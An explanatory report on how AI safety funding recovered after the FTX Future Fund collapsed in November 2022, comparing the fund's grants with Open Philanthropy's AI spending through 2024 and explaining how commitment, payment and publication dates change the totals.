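# How quickly AI safety funding recovered after the FTX collapse, 2023 to 2024

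## What the Future Fund was and who else paid for AI safety

AI safety is work to reduce severe risks from advanced artificial intelligence, such as systems that escape human control or help someone cause a catastrophe. It includes technical research, policy work and training new people for both. Much of the research concerns alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the aims its developers intend. AI companies pay for some AI safety work. In early 2022, much of the rest depended on a few very rich donors and the grantmakers who advised them. The FTX Future Fund was the newest of the large funders. It drew most of its money from Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, and ran from February 2022 until the exchange collapsed that November.

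### What the money buys

AI safety funding mostly pays for people's time. *Future Fund June 2022 Update* (Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues, 2022) lists awards that give a fair idea of the range. One researcher received $42,600 for a salary and computing power. Cornell University received $1.5 million so that a mathematics professor, with students and collaborators, could work on alignment theory. Up to $490,000 went to a summer programme in which as many as 100 students would spend nine weeks on machine learning and its safety. The fund also gave the Federation of American Scientists, a Washington think tank, $1 million to support a researcher and an assistant for three years on AI policy and skilled immigration, or roughly $167,000 per person per year.

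Researchers without an employer live on stipends. Oliver Habryka, who helped manage a small-grants fund called the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), started from industry pay minus 30% when setting them, according to the fund's grant report, *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023). One alignment researcher was to get $220,000 for a year. Another got $100,000 as half of a two-year stipend, which makes the full stipend $100,000 a year. At these rates, $1 million pays for between four and ten researchers for a year, and losing a grant of ordinary size often means losing one person's income.

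### The Future Fund, February to November 2022

The FTX Future Fund launched in 2022 with a staff of four: Nick Beckstead as chief executive, Leopold Aschenbrenner, William MacAskill and Ketan Ramakrishnan. Three of Bankman-Fried's associates, Caroline Ellison, Gary Wang and Nishad Singh, also contributed large sums. The fund's areas of interest included AI, pandemics, economic growth and effective altruism, the movement that tries to work out where money and effort do the most good. It planned to give away at least $100 million in its first year. Its stated aim for that year was to test ways of giving money quickly and at scale, and it had used three by mid-June.

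| Channel | Grants and investments | Total | Average size | Number in AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regranting | 168 | $31M | $185,000 | 60 |
| Open call | 69 | $27M | $390,000 | 15 |
| Staff-led | 25 | $73M | $2.9M | 1 |

Regranting meant letting people outside the staff choose grants. The fund began with 20 regrantors in late February and had more than 100 by early April, each with a budget between $100,000 and a few million dollars. When a regrantor proposed a grant, the staff screened it for harms and conflicts of interest and usually answered within 72 hours. The fund paid regrantors based on the volume and quality of their grants. It set aside more than $100 million for a trial due to run until the autumn, but by June over half of the regrantors had made no grants. Beckstead and colleagues liked regranting best because the staff would not otherwise have heard of most of the grants.

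The open call ran for three weeks from 28 February, drew more than 1,700 applications and funded 4% of them. The staff had hoped to attract founders from outside the effective altruism community but mostly failed. They found the reviewing slow and had no plans for a second call in the following months.

Staff-led grants were the traditional kind, in which the fund's own people heard of a project and paid for it. These 25 grants made up over half of the money. The largest were $15 million to Longview Philanthropy, a grantmaker, and about $14 million to the Centre for Effective Altruism, which runs conferences and supports student groups. Another $10 million was an investment in a company developing a Covid-19 vaccine, so the fund's total is a poor measure of its support for AI safety.

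Regranting was the fund's main channel for AI safety, producing 60 of its 76 AI awards and a little over half of its AI money. Across all subjects, 119 of the 262 awards were for less than $50,000, and together these came to about $2 million. Many of those who depended on the fund were therefore individuals and very new projects, which had found it unusually quick and easy to deal with.

The Future Fund's staff resigned on 10 November 2022 in an open letter that raised possible "deception or dishonesty" at FTX (Reynolds 2022, *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried's charity FTX Future Fund have quit*). Beckstead, Aschenbrenner, Balwit, Ramakrishnan and MacAskill signed the letter. FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day. Some grantees had made plans around money that would never arrive, and others had to return what they had received.

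### The other funders

Open Philanthropy was the largest funder of AI safety before the Future Fund appeared and remained so after it closed. It grew out of the charity evaluator GiveWell, became independent in 2017 and took the name Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna, through their foundation Good Ventures. Berger (2024), in *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024*, stressed that Open Philanthropy is not a foundation, and that it recommends grants while the couple decide what happens to their fortune. It never took money from FTX, but it supported some of the same organisations. It was poorly placed to replace the Future Fund immediately because its available assets fell by about half during 2022, largely because Meta's share price dropped. It had paused new commitments on global catastrophic risks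 (GCR), its heading for AI, pandemics and related dangers, and lifted the pause only in early 2023.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) holds application rounds for donors, chiefly Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. SFF's *Apply for Funding to do Speculative AI Safety Work* describes it as a "virtual fund", meaning that it organises the applications and their evaluation, and the donors then pay. Jed McCaleb, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur, was the other donor named for the last round before the Future Fund opened. *The Survival and Flourishing Fund grant applications open* (2021) put that round at $8 million to $12 million. SFF also has volunteers with budgets for faster "speculation grants", similar to the Future Fund's regranting.

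The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) belonged to EA Funds, a group of donation funds within effective altruism, and specialised in small, early grants. Despite the similar name, it had no connection with the Future Fund. Between 2017 and 2026 it made more than 820 grants totalling just under $35 million, according to EA Funds, or about $42,000 each. In 2026 the LTFF's *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* announced that the fund's managers were stepping back and closing it. EA Funds opened a successor, the Transformative AI Fund.

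Open Philanthropy supplied around 45% of the LTFF's funding in 2022, so adding the two funders' grants together counts some dollars twice. Including Longview's $15 million could also lead to double-counting, since Longview's role was to pass on money from other donors.

### From a recommendation to a line in a database

A grant has several dates and sometimes several sizes, and a yearly total depends on which of them the person counting has used.

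At Open Philanthropy, investigating a grant typically takes one to three months, or four to six for complex and multi-year grants, and senior staff then approve or reject the grant. According to Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process*, staff recommend approved grants to whichever body holds the money, which may be Good Ventures or a donor-advised fund (an account at a public charity from which a donor proposes gifts). That body makes its own legal checks and can refuse, but more than 99.5% of the grants approved by senior staff have been paid.

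Over the long run, Open Philanthropy pays out about as much as it recommends, but the payments come later. In 2024 the median wait from approval to payment was 22 days for individuals and American nonprofits, 40 days for foreign nonprofits, 50 for American universities and 76 for foreign ones. Open Philanthropy had earlier warned that especially complicated grants could take three to six months or more. A grant to a British university approved in November will usually be paid the following year.

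Commitments, or promises of money, widen the gap because they can cover several years. If a funder promises $3 million in November 2022 and pays it in three equal parts each January from 2023, a count of commitments records all $3 million in 2022, while a count of payments records $1 million in each of 2023, 2024 and 2025. Counting commitments therefore makes funding appear to drop in 2023, although the grantee receives the same payments either way.

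The total for SFF's 2024 round also depends on how it is counted. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) lists $19.01 million in recommended grants. Speculation grants had already delivered $3.99 million of this, plus $0.85 million beyond the round's recommendations, so Tallinn had paid $4.84 million and had $15.02 million still to pay. SFF warned that some of the listed grants might never happen and that others might be added later. The round comes to about $5 million counting only money already paid, $19 million counting the recommendations, or $20 million counting the recommendations and the extra speculation grants.

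The LTFF's totals differ even within a single report. For January 2022 to April 2023, Bergal and colleagues reported $13.0 million in recommended grants and $12.16 million paid, under a heading that put total grants at $12.6 million. The heading also gave a single payout date, 1 April 2023, for all sixteen months of grants. Sorting by that date counts all of the 2022 grants in 2023, which overstates the recovery.

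The Future Fund is the extreme case because grantees could end up returning money it had paid them. In late 2023, Effective Ventures, the charity group that then housed the Centre for Effective Altruism, agreed to pay the FTX bankruptcy estate $26,786,503. According to Effective Ventures' *EV updates*, this equalled everything it had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. The Charity Commission's *Charity Inquiry* recorded that the British arm returned about $4.2 million, which leaves about $22.5 million for the American arm. The settlement therefore offset whatever FTX had paid towards the Centre's $14 million grant. A total for 2022 will differ considerably depending on whether it counts what the Future Fund promised, what it paid, or what grantees were able to keep.

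Coefficient Giving usually adds a grant to its database within a few months of making it, according to its *Our Process for Publishing Grants*, but it sometimes waits for the grantee's own announcement and may enter several similar grants as one. A few grants are never published. Open Philanthropy's *Our process for publishing grant pages* gave safety, privacy and politically contentious work as reasons, and also mentioned delays from a backlog. At the LTFF, 52 grantees asked that their grants not be publicly reported. Those grants totaled $1.41 million, about a tenth of the money in that period. Grants can also disappear from a list after publication. A reader of the Future Fund's launch post noticed that a $470,000 grant listed on the fund's site at the end of August 2022 was later missing.

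First estimates of funding for recent years therefore tend to be too low. Most estimates of AI safety funding still rely on published grants, because those are what outsiders can count. Payments are better evidence of how much money reached the field in a given year, while commitments are better evidence of how much an organisation could plan on when it hired. A grantee may also spend a multi-year grant long after receiving it, so an organisation that received two years' funding in early 2022 might not have been affected by the loss of the Future Fund until 2024.

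### Timeline, February 2022 to December 2024

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Late February 2022 | The Future Fund launches; its open call starts on 28 February |
| 21 March 2022 | The open call closes |
| 1 July 2022 | The Future Fund reports 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million |
| 10 November 2022 | The Future Fund's staff resign |
| 11 November 2022 | FTX files for bankruptcy |
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
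| Early 2023 | Open Philanthropy lifts its pause on new GCR commitments |
| 24 April 2023 | The British government announces £100 million for a taskforce on advanced AI models |
| 25 October 2023 | The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, announces a $10 million AI safety fund |
| 14 December 2023 | OpenAI announces $10 million in grants for outside safety research |
| Late 2023 | Effective Ventures announces its settlement with the FTX estate |
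| 22 May 2024 | The Charity Commission closes its inquiry into Effective Ventures' British arm |
| July to December 2024 | SFF holds its single round of the year, with Tallinn as the funder |

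## How much funding had been expected in 2022

The collapse of the Future Fund took away the money it was giving and the much larger sum people expected it to give. The date at which AI safety funding recovered therefore depends on which of three baselines is used. The actual 2022 level is what all funders, including the Future Fund, gave to AI safety that year. The projected 2022 level is what they would have given if the fund had kept up its pace or carried out its plans. The expected path is the growth in later years that funders and grantees were counting on before November 2022. The actual and projected levels differ only in the Future Fund's AI money, since both include the same grants from other funders.

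### The fund's AI grants

Beckstead and colleagues labelled 76 of the 262 awards (29%) in the fund's June 2022 report as "Artificial Intelligence". Those awards were worth $20 million, or 15% of the total of about $132 million. AI made up about 35% of the money given by regrantors ($11 million of $31 million), 19% in the open call ($5 million of $27 million) and 7% of staff-led money ($5 million of $73 million).

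Two $5 million awards made up about half of the $20 million. One was the only staff-led AI grant. The other, almost certainly under the same label, was a regrant to Ought, a nonprofit developing Elicit, a research assistant built on a language model. The fund saw Elicit as a contribution to research on how people can supervise AI systems. The remaining 74 awards averaged about $135,000.

The AI category probably leaves out some relevant money. The fund gave another $34 million under "Effective Altruism", some of which paid for things AI safety researchers used. For example, $2 million went to Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the LessWrong forum and kept an office for effective altruist organisations. But the largest item in the category was $14 million for the Centre for Effective Altruism, which served many causes. Counting the whole category would raise the AI total to $54 million,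 or 41% of everything the fund gave, which is surely too much. Counting a quarter of it gives about $28 million. The "Other" category seems to contain less relevant money, since $15 million of its $16 million was evidently the grant to Longview Philanthropy, for work that included nuclear weapons policy and global priorities research. None of these figures includes the roughly $500 million that FTX and its executives invested in the AI company Anthropic, which was not a Future Fund grant.

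Labels caused a worse error in the other direction. A reader of *Historical EA funding data*, a tally of public grants from August 2022, commented that by their calculation the Future Fund had given $20 million to AI that year and Open Philanthropy only $1.8 million. The tally's compiler replied that Open Philanthropy's downloadable database shows only one label per grant. One grant of over $13 million from March 2022 was labeled both AI and "Longtermism", but the download showed only "Longtermism", the broader label.

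### Later totals, and what grantees received

The fund kept making grants after June, but its later totals have no breakdown by subject and are hard to reconcile. Fortune (2022) reported that it had awarded $160 million by 1 September. Inside Philanthropy found the same figure on the fund's website after the collapse but could not tell how much more the fund had promised (*The Philanthropic Fallout from the Collapse of FTX and Sam Bankman-Fried*, 2022). ChainCatcher treated the $160 million as grants by the fund's staff only and added over $50 million from regrantors (*The FTX charity fund Future Fund has committed over $210 million*, 2022).

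ChainCatcher, a cryptocurrency news site, is not a strong source, but its reading that the $160 million excluded regrants is plausible. Staff-led grants and the open call had reached $100 million by June, not counting regrants. If the $160 million included regrants, the fund had added only $28 million over the summer, barely more than the $25 million of grants it already expected to make soon. However, Gamboa (2022) reported that the FTX Foundation and related nonprofits put their donations to all causes at $190 million, which is less than ChainCatcher's total for the Future Fund alone.

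The lowest figure, $90 million, comes from a New York Times article carried by the Indian newspaper Deccan Herald. In October 2022 the FTX Foundation said it had given away $140 million, including $90 million through the Future Fund. The fund had already reported $132 million in June, so the $90 million may count only payments made, or it may be out of date. The Times could not establish how much had reached recipients and how much the fund had planned to pay in instalments over several years.

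The most useful estimate for AI safety alone comes from Stephen McAleese's post *An overview of the AI safety funding situation*, updated in January 2025. McAleese used the fund's grants database to estimate about $32 million in grants between February and August 2022. The $12 million difference from the fund's own figure could reflect new grants, a wider definition of AI safety, or both.

McAleese left out grants made after 1 August because many recipients of donations made in the three months before the bankruptcy had to return them. This cutoff is sensible, but it does not neatly separate money grantees kept from money they lost. Effective Ventures' settlement, for instance, covered money from the whole of 2022. McAleese also warns that the $32 million could be too high because some earlier grants may not have been fully paid. Grantees may have kept a few autumn grants, which would make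 the figure slightly too low.

The $32 million is still the best figure for the Future Fund's contribution to actual 2022 funding, as long as it is read as commitments. The amount paid could have been less than half that. If the $90 million counted payments, and 15% of it again went to AI, AI projects received about $14 million.

### Projecting a full year

The fund published no forecast of its AI spending for 2022. The projections here are simple arithmetic on the numbers above, and their accuracy depends on the assumptions behind them.

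One way to estimate the expected funding is to extend the fund's early pace over a full year. Its June figures cover about three and a half months, from its launch at the end of February to the middle of June. Dividing $20 million by 3.5 gives $5.7 million a month, or roughly $70 million over twelve months. McAleese's count of $32 million over five months gives a similar $77 million a year, though the two counts include many of the same grants.

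$70 million is probably too high an estimate for 2022. The fund did not exist in January and February, and ten months at the same pace would come to $57 million. The open call supplied $5 million of the $20 million, and the staff had no plans to repeat it soon. Without the two $5 million awards, the annual rate drops to about $34 million. A few months of grants are also a small sample to project from, especially when the funder is new and deliberately trying out different ways of giving.

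Funding might also have risen above its early pace. If regrantors had spent their full $100 million, with the same 35% going to AI, regranting alone would have supplied $35 million for AI safety. The staff also planned to test prizes and recruit founders for new projects. But over half of the regrantors were still inactive in June, so they might well not have spent their full budgets.

The other way is to start from the range the fund announced for its first year, a minimum of $100 million and up to $1 billion. At a 15% share, AI safety would have received between $15 million and $150 million. The bottom of this range was out of date by June, when the fund had already passed $100 million overall and $20 million for AI. The top reflects how much money the fund thought it could find. For comparison, McAleese itemised $111.2 million for the whole field in 2024.

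*Effective altruism and the current funding situation* (MacAskill, 2022) leads to an intermediate figure. MacAskill, who worked at the fund but wrote in a personal capacity, supposed in May for the sake of argument that it would give $300 million that year. AI's 15% share of that would be $45 million. The fund was giving faster than this at the time. Its $132 million in three and a half months is about $453 million a year, and 15% of that is $68 million, close to the $70 million from the first calculation. The two methods therefore differ only in how much they assume the fund would have spent in total. The September figures suggest that the fund may have slowed down. Totals of $160 million or $210 million six months after the launch imply $320 million or $420 million a year, which would put AI's share at $48 million or $63 million.

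| Basis for the fund's total | Total for all causes | AI safety at 15% |
|---|---|---|
| Bottom of the announced range | $100M | $15M |
| MacAskill's supposition | $300M | $45M |
| $160M in six months, over a year | $320M | $48M |
| Early pace, over ten months | $377M | $57M |
| $210M in six months, over a year | $420M | $63M |
| Early pace, over a year | $453M | $68M |
| Top of the announced range | $1,000M | $150M |

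The 15% share is the weakest part of the table because it depends on which channel would have grown. If the fund had given $300 million, AI safety would have received about $106 million with the regrantors' mix of causes, or about $21 million with the mix in the staff-led grants.

An outside estimate from the time was much more cautious. The full-year projection for 2022 in *Historical EA funding data* raised FTX's spending on effective altruism's own infrastructure from $35 million to only $41.6 million, or 19%. Adding the $25 million of grants the fund expected to make soon to the $132 million it had already made gives exactly the same percentage rise, so the projection seems to have included those expected grants and nothing after them. The same percentage rise for AI gives $24 million for the year, less than McAleese found by the start of August.

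A range of $45 million to $70 million seems reasonable for the Future Fund's part of the funding projected for 2022. That puts projected funding $13 million to $38 million above actual funding. By this estimate, the collapse cost AI safety a sizeable amount in 2022, but one that a single large donor could replace.

### The money people were counting on

Funding was expected to be much higher in later years. *FTX Future Fund and Longtermism*, a forecast from early 2022, estimated that Open Philanthropy was granting around $100 million a year to longtermist causes, which are chosen for their effect on the distant future and prominently include AI and pandemics. It put other donors' giving at about a fifth of that. If the FTX Future Fund gave $100 million, the minimum it had promised, it would supply about 45% of the total and nearly double existing funding.

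Estimates then put Bankman-Fried's fortune at $24 billion, and he said he intended to give away essentially all of it. MacAskill assumed a 5% real return and calculated that even $300 million in grants would fall $1.2 billion short of the yearly return on the assets of Bankman-Fried and Gary Wang. Giving away only the return would therefore have meant spending $1.5 billion a year. A 15% share for AI safety would have been $225 million a year, about seven times what McAleese counted for 2022. MacAskill doubted that fields such as AI risk had enough organisations to use such sums well, and urged people to start projects that could grow with the money. He also warned that the total could fall a lot, "especially if FTX crashes".

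Bankman-Fried told the New York Times in October 2022 that there was no endowment because his wealth was not liquid enough, and he described his giving as "more of a pay-as-we-go thing", according to Deccan Herald. The Future Fund could therefore pay grants only while FTX's founders remained rich and willing to give.

Open Philanthropy had made the same mistake as many grantees. According to Berger, before the collapse it predicted that the Future Fund would eventually grant tens of billions of dollars to reduce global catastrophic risks, a prediction Berger calls very wrong in hindsight. Dropping it cut Open Philanthropy's estimate of future funding for the area by more than half, so it had expected the Future Fund to supply more than all other funders combined.

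In October 2023, *Observations on the funding landscape of EA and AI safety* put the average loss at several hundred million dollars a year, compared with what people had expected a year earlier. This covers all the causes the fund supported. If "several hundred million" means $300 million to $500 million, a 15% share for AI safety is $45 million to $75 million a year, close to the projected level for 2022. Giving away $20 billion at $500 million a year would take 40 years, so Open Philanthropy's forecast must have covered several decades or assumed that the fund would later give much more each year. No single annual figure can describe expected funding, because it may have been only modestly above the projected level for the first few years and after that depended on the value of a cryptocurrency exchange.

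These expectations also affected what other funders did in 2022 and before. Open Philanthropy helped pay for Wytham Abbey, an event venue in Oxford, when FTX's commitments had made money seem plentiful and lowered Open Philanthropy's own standard for grants. It later asked the owner, Effective Ventures, to sell. Berger regrets not objecting at the time, mainly because of the damage to effective altruism's reputation. But he does not think it is a problem in itself that some grants look worse after expected funding halves, since a funder with no such grants would have been spending too cautiously before. The actual 2022 level is therefore a somewhat inflated benchmark, because some of that spending made sense only if much more money was on the way.

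### What the loss did to the value of the next dollar

Berger also explains how the loss of forecast funding changed Open Philanthropy's reasoning about its own grants. Where it lacks clear data, it assumes that the returns to grantmaking are logarithmic. If a field receives total funding *x*, the good done is *k* × log(*x*), where *k* is a constant. The value of one more dollar is the slope of that curve, *k*/*x*, so it is inversely proportional to total funding. The next dollar therefore does about 1% more good in a field with 1% less money, and twice as much good in a field with half the money.

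Funders are supposed to pay for the best projects first. When a large funder leaves, the field does less good in total, but the next dollar does more because it can go to a good project that lost its support instead of to a weaker one. In general, if a fraction *f* of the funding disappears, the value of the next dollar is multiplied by 1/(1 − *f*), so losing a quarter of the money raises it by a third and losing 60% multiplies it by two and a half. Open Philanthropy thought that more than half of the expected funding had gone, so it concluded that an extra dollar for catastrophic risks would now do more than twice as much good.

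This conclusion depends heavily on using expected funding. The Future Fund's share of actual AI safety grants in 2022 was much smaller than its share of the funding that Open Philanthropy expected over the following decades, so a calculation from actual grants would have produced a much smaller increase. The result also depends on the choice of a logarithm. Halving total funding would raise the value of the next dollar by 41% if that value fell with the square root of the total, and would quadruple it if the value fell with the square. Berger presents the logarithm as a default, not as something Open Philanthropy had measured, so "more than twice" is best read as a rough guide to the size of the change.

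If an additional dollar is more valuable, grants must also meet a stricter standard, and this was the effect that applicants saw. Karnofsky (2022), Open Philanthropy's co-founder, wrote in *Some comments on recent FTX-related events* on 10 November 2022 that the organization would have more projects to choose from and would have to fund a smaller percentage of them. Readers disagreed about what this should mean for the Future Fund's grantees. One argued that Open Philanthropy should spend considerably more over the next year or so, because many of the grantees' projects had already passed a review and started work, and abandoning them would discourage future founders. Another, James Ozden, replied that the Future Fund had approved the projects when money was abundant, so its approval did not show that they met a stricter standard. Ozden suggested three-month grants to help people move on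 from projects that did not meet it.

Open Philanthropy then tried to work out how much stricter to be. Karnofsky's *We're no longer "pausing most new longtermist funding commitments"* (2023) describes how staff sorted nearly all of its longtermist grants from the previous 18 months, along with some made by FTX's funders, into tiers by value for money. About 40% of Open Philanthropy's own grant dollars would clearly have met the new standard, and about 70% would have met it under certain conditions. Karnofsky's best single guess was 55%, though he called the exercise "very messy". The FTX collapse explains only part of the change, because Meta's lower share price and the growth of the field had also pushed the standard up.

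Even so, Karnofsky expected Open Philanthropy's longtermist spending to stay flat or rise, because so many more good projects now lacked a funder. Under the logarithmic assumption, the next dollar would return to its earlier value only if expected funding doubled again while the number of good projects stayed the same. Berger estimated that the number of projects meeting Open Philanthropy's standard had been growing by around 50% a year, though perhaps more slowly recently. Funding could therefore exceed its 2022 level while good projects remained harder to fund than before the collapse.

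## Open Philanthropy's AI spending from 2022 to 2024

With the Future Fund gone, the speed of the recovery depended mostly on Open Philanthropy. Although it now valued each extra dollar for catastrophic risks more highly, its published AI safety grants fell by more than a third in 2023 and were still below their 2022 level in 2024. Its own figure for 2024, released in 2026, is more than twice the total of its published grants for that year but covers a different range of work.

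| Year | All causes | Published AI safety grants | Technical grants, excluding evaluations | Technical work, security and fieldbuilding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Over $650M | $73M | $62M | – |
| 2023 | Over $750M | $46M | $43M | – |
| 2024 | About $670M | $63.6M | $11M (projected in October) | $168M |
| 2025 | Over $1,000M | – | – | $351M |

McAleese counted the published grants using Open Philanthropy's database. The figures that exclude evaluations, which are tests of what AI systems can do, come from a separate October 2024 analysis of the same database. The 2024 total for all causes is calculated from Open Philanthropy's reported growth in 2025, and Open Philanthropy supplied the remaining figures.

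### A record year on shrinking assets

Open Philanthropy began 2022 planning to roughly double its grants that year, from about $400 million in 2021, and to triple them by 2025. But the stock market fell, and midway through the year it scaled back. Health charities recommended by GiveWell received $350 million instead of the $500 million tentatively planned. Open Philanthropy still recommended over $650 million in grants in 2022, more than in any earlier year, according to Berger's *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023*.

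The $73 million that McAleese counted for AI safety in 2022 depends partly on when large multi-year grants were made. In 2021, for example, Open Philanthropy gave $11 million over five years to the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research group in Berkeley. Some of the 2022 grants probably also paid for work in later years, so the money grantees had available may have fallen less in 2023 than the totals did.

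By March 2024, Open Philanthropy's available assets had regained about half the value they lost in 2022, according to Berger. For every $100 available at the end of 2021, Open Philanthropy had about $50 a year later and $75 in early 2024. Moskovitz was also gradually moving money out of Meta shares, so another fall in their price would do less damage.

The loss of assets explains the cuts in health spending better than it explains the slow growth in AI spending. Berger explains that the health projects Open Philanthropy considers mostly do a similar amount of good per dollar, close to the minimum standard for a grant. Projects on catastrophic risks vary much more. If health projects produced between 0.9 and 1.1 units of good per dollar and projects on catastrophic risks produced between 0.1 and 10, raising the standard from 0.9 to 1.2 would rule out all the health projects but only a few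 of the others. A funder that has lost money should therefore cut health spending more, as Open Philanthropy did. It roughly doubled its standard for health grants and later limited its support for GiveWell's charities to $100 million a year.

### The pause and the higher standard

On 10 November 2022, Karnofsky announced a pause on most new commitments on AI, pandemics and the growth of the effective altruism community. Staff kept existing calls for applications open but mostly stopped assessing submissions. They honoured earlier commitments and still made some urgent grants, especially small ones. Three of the AI grants McAleese lists are from that November: $5.16 million to the Center for AI Safety, $1.25 million to the Alignment Research Center and $100,000 for research by Jacob Steinhardt, a professor at Berkeley. Staff may have approved them before the pause began.

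Staff stopped applying the pause about a month before Karnofsky announced its end on 30 January 2023, so it lasted around seven weeks. It could have delayed grants over the winter, but it cannot explain a low total for the whole of 2023.

The higher standard for grants had a longer effect. To set it, staff assumed that between 30% and 50% of Open Philanthropy's money would go to longtermist causes. They then estimated how much they would have to give each year to use up that money in 20 to 50 years, and looked at which past grants would have fitted within different budgets. Ignoring investment returns, the calculation is

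annual budget = assets × longtermist share ÷ number of years.

McAleese put Moskovitz's net worth at over $12 billion. With assets of $12 billion, the formula gives a range from $72 million a year (30% spent over 50 years) to $300 million a year (50% spent over 20 years). These numbers are only an illustration, because net worth is not the same as the assets available for grants and the budget had to cover pandemics as well as AI. Still, a fourfold range leaves a lot to judgement, and the staff relied heavily on intuition to choose the final standard.

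Karnofsky estimated that 55% of recent grant money would have met the new standard. That share of the $73 million in AI grants from 2022 is $40 million, close to the $46 million that McAleese counted for 2023. The match may be a coincidence, because the 55% also covered grants for pandemics and community-building, and former Future Fund grantees were now applying too. Still, the higher standard could explain the whole fall in 2023 without any shortage of cash.

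It does not explain why growth was slow afterwards. Berger estimated that the number of projects above the standard was growing by about 50% a year, a rate at which it would double in 1.7 years. Open Philanthropy could have funded all of this growth only with enough people to find and assess the projects.

### More staff but little more money in 2023

In March 2024, Berger described the previous year's expansion as "more about staffing than funding". Grants for catastrophic risks had not increased much yet. Open Philanthropy had launched a large hiring round in autumn 2023, and by March it was close to making ten to fifteen hires. Most of these people could not have affected grants in 2023.

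The staff shortage went back several years. Between 2019 and 2022, Open Philanthropy's grants for catastrophic risks grew more than sevenfold, while the number of programme staff working on them only doubled. Berger concluded that Open Philanthropy had hired too slowly and lacked the staff to take up all the opportunities that appeared when concern about AI rose. Few other funders had worked on these risks, so there were few experienced people to recruit. Berger also thought the organisation had done too little to give others a chance to lead. Until January 2024, three of the four most senior programme leaders in the area had been at Open Philanthropy for at least eight years and the fourth for five.

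Open Philanthropy's leadership was changing at the same time. Karnofsky, who was co-chief executive with Berger, went on leave in March 2023 to work directly on AI safety and did not return to the job. Berger, who had run the health side, became sole chief executive that July. Howie Lempel, one of the organization's earliest employees, came back as interim head of the work on catastrophic risks. He was still learning the role in March 2024, and a strategy for expanding the area was not due until later that year.

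Open Philanthropy also spent 2023 deciding how to divide its money between health and catastrophic risks. This review, which began at the end of 2022, delayed at least one new programme. In March 2023, Open Philanthropy was about to look for someone to run its work on lead poisoning, but it waited because it did not know what its budget would be. The programme received its own budget six months later. Berger mentions no similar delay for AI, although the review covered the AI budget too.

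The review's conclusion favoured AI. Open Philanthropy would aim to roughly double its spending on catastrophic risks over the next few years if it found enough good projects. It would keep the higher standard, partly because Berger wanted to avoid the "rashness and profligacy" of some grants from the FTX period. It planned to revisit how it divided its money before the end of 2026.

One reader thought the plan was far too cautious. After a brief look at recent grants, the reader guessed that Open Philanthropy had spent at most $150 million on AI risk in the past year. Doubling that to $300 million would be less than 2% of the $20 billion the reader assumed Open Philanthropy could eventually spend. Open Philanthropy's staff replied that spending was low mainly because they lacked staff, and that they could not find as many qualified candidates for AI roles as they wanted. Another possibility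 raised in the exchange was to give away more money per hour of staff time.

Open Philanthropy spent some of the available time on former Future Fund grantees, whom it invited to apply for funding. Its capacity-building team, which supports training and careers in work on catastrophic risks, led the effort. Berger says these applications led to strong opportunities across the portfolio. The resulting grants were the most direct way Open Philanthropy replaced the lost money, but they had to fit within a total that barely grew in 2023.

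### Reconciling the figures for 2024

McAleese counted $63.6 million in published AI safety grants for 2024, 38% more than in 2023 but 13% less than in 2022. A reader of the same post had earlier projected $80 million for the year, based on Open Philanthropy's past giving.

Open Philanthropy committed roughly $50 million to technical AI safety research in 2024, according to *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* (Berger, 2025). About $25 million of this went to benchmarks for agents, which are systems built on language models that carry out multi-step tasks. *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (Coefficient Giving, 2026) reported a much larger 2024 commitment of $168 million to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding. Fieldbuilding means helping people enter the field, for example through courses, fellowships and career advice.

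The two official figures are compatible if the $168 million includes the $50 million, which would leave $118 million for security and fieldbuilding. Most of that probably went to fieldbuilding, since Berger says that nobody at Open Philanthropy had clearly been in charge of the security work in recent years.

An outside count can easily miss fieldbuilding because Open Philanthropy's database lists much of it under a heading other than AI. MATS, a programme that pairs new AI safety researchers with experienced mentors, trains more than 100 people a year. Open Philanthropy's *AI Safety Support* records two grants for it in May 2024, totalling $2.38 million, under "Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building". McAleese included an earlier MATS grant of $457,000 in the list for 2022, so that count captured at least some fieldbuilding.

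Other omissions are too small to explain the gap between $63.6 million and $168 million. Berger says the database generally leaves out grants funded by donors other than Good Ventures. Those donors supplied about 15% of the money Open Philanthropy raised or directed in 2024. If the same share applied to AI safety, McAleese's total would rise to $75 million. Some grants are also published late. The October 2024 analysis included only $28 million of the year's technical grants, $22 million less than the final total. Even if all $22 million was still missing when McAleese counted in January 2025, adding it and then allowing for other donors would bring the total to only $101 million. The remaining $67 million must come mainly from differences in what each count includes.

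The $168 million is therefore the better guide to how much Open Philanthropy gave to the field as a whole, but it is an imprecise measure of AI safety funding. The capacity-building team works on all catastrophic risks, so some of the fieldbuilding money may have supported people working on pandemics, or effective altruism more generally. The total also seems to leave out AI governance and policy, whose separate team held its first open call for proposals in 2024.

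The $168 million covers a different range of work from the $73 million of published grants in 2022, so the two figures don't show that spending more than doubled. Open Philanthropy has given no 2022 figure for the same range, but its funding for catastrophic risks as a whole can be roughly compared. According to Berger, about 30% of its funding through 2022 went to longtermist causes. If that share held in 2022 itself, they received about $195 million. For 2024, adding the $30 million that Coefficient Giving reports for biosecurity to the $168 million gives $198 million, not counting any AI policy grants.

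The 30% figure may be wrong for 2022, since it seems to cover all of Open Philanthropy's giving up to then. But GiveWell's charities received $350 million in 2022, leaving roughly $300 million for everything else, including animal welfare and scientific research. On this evidence, spending on catastrophic risks in 2024 was probably somewhat higher than in 2022, but far from double.

### How far technical research fell

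The October 2024 analysis of the grants database suggested that funding for technical research had fallen much more sharply. It found $28 million in technical grants for 2024, 68% of which was for evaluations and benchmarks. About $9 million went to all other technical work, such as interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) and robustness (how well a model behaves in unusual conditions or under attack). The projected full-year total for this other work was $11 million, down from $43 million in 2023 and 82% below the $62 million of 2022.

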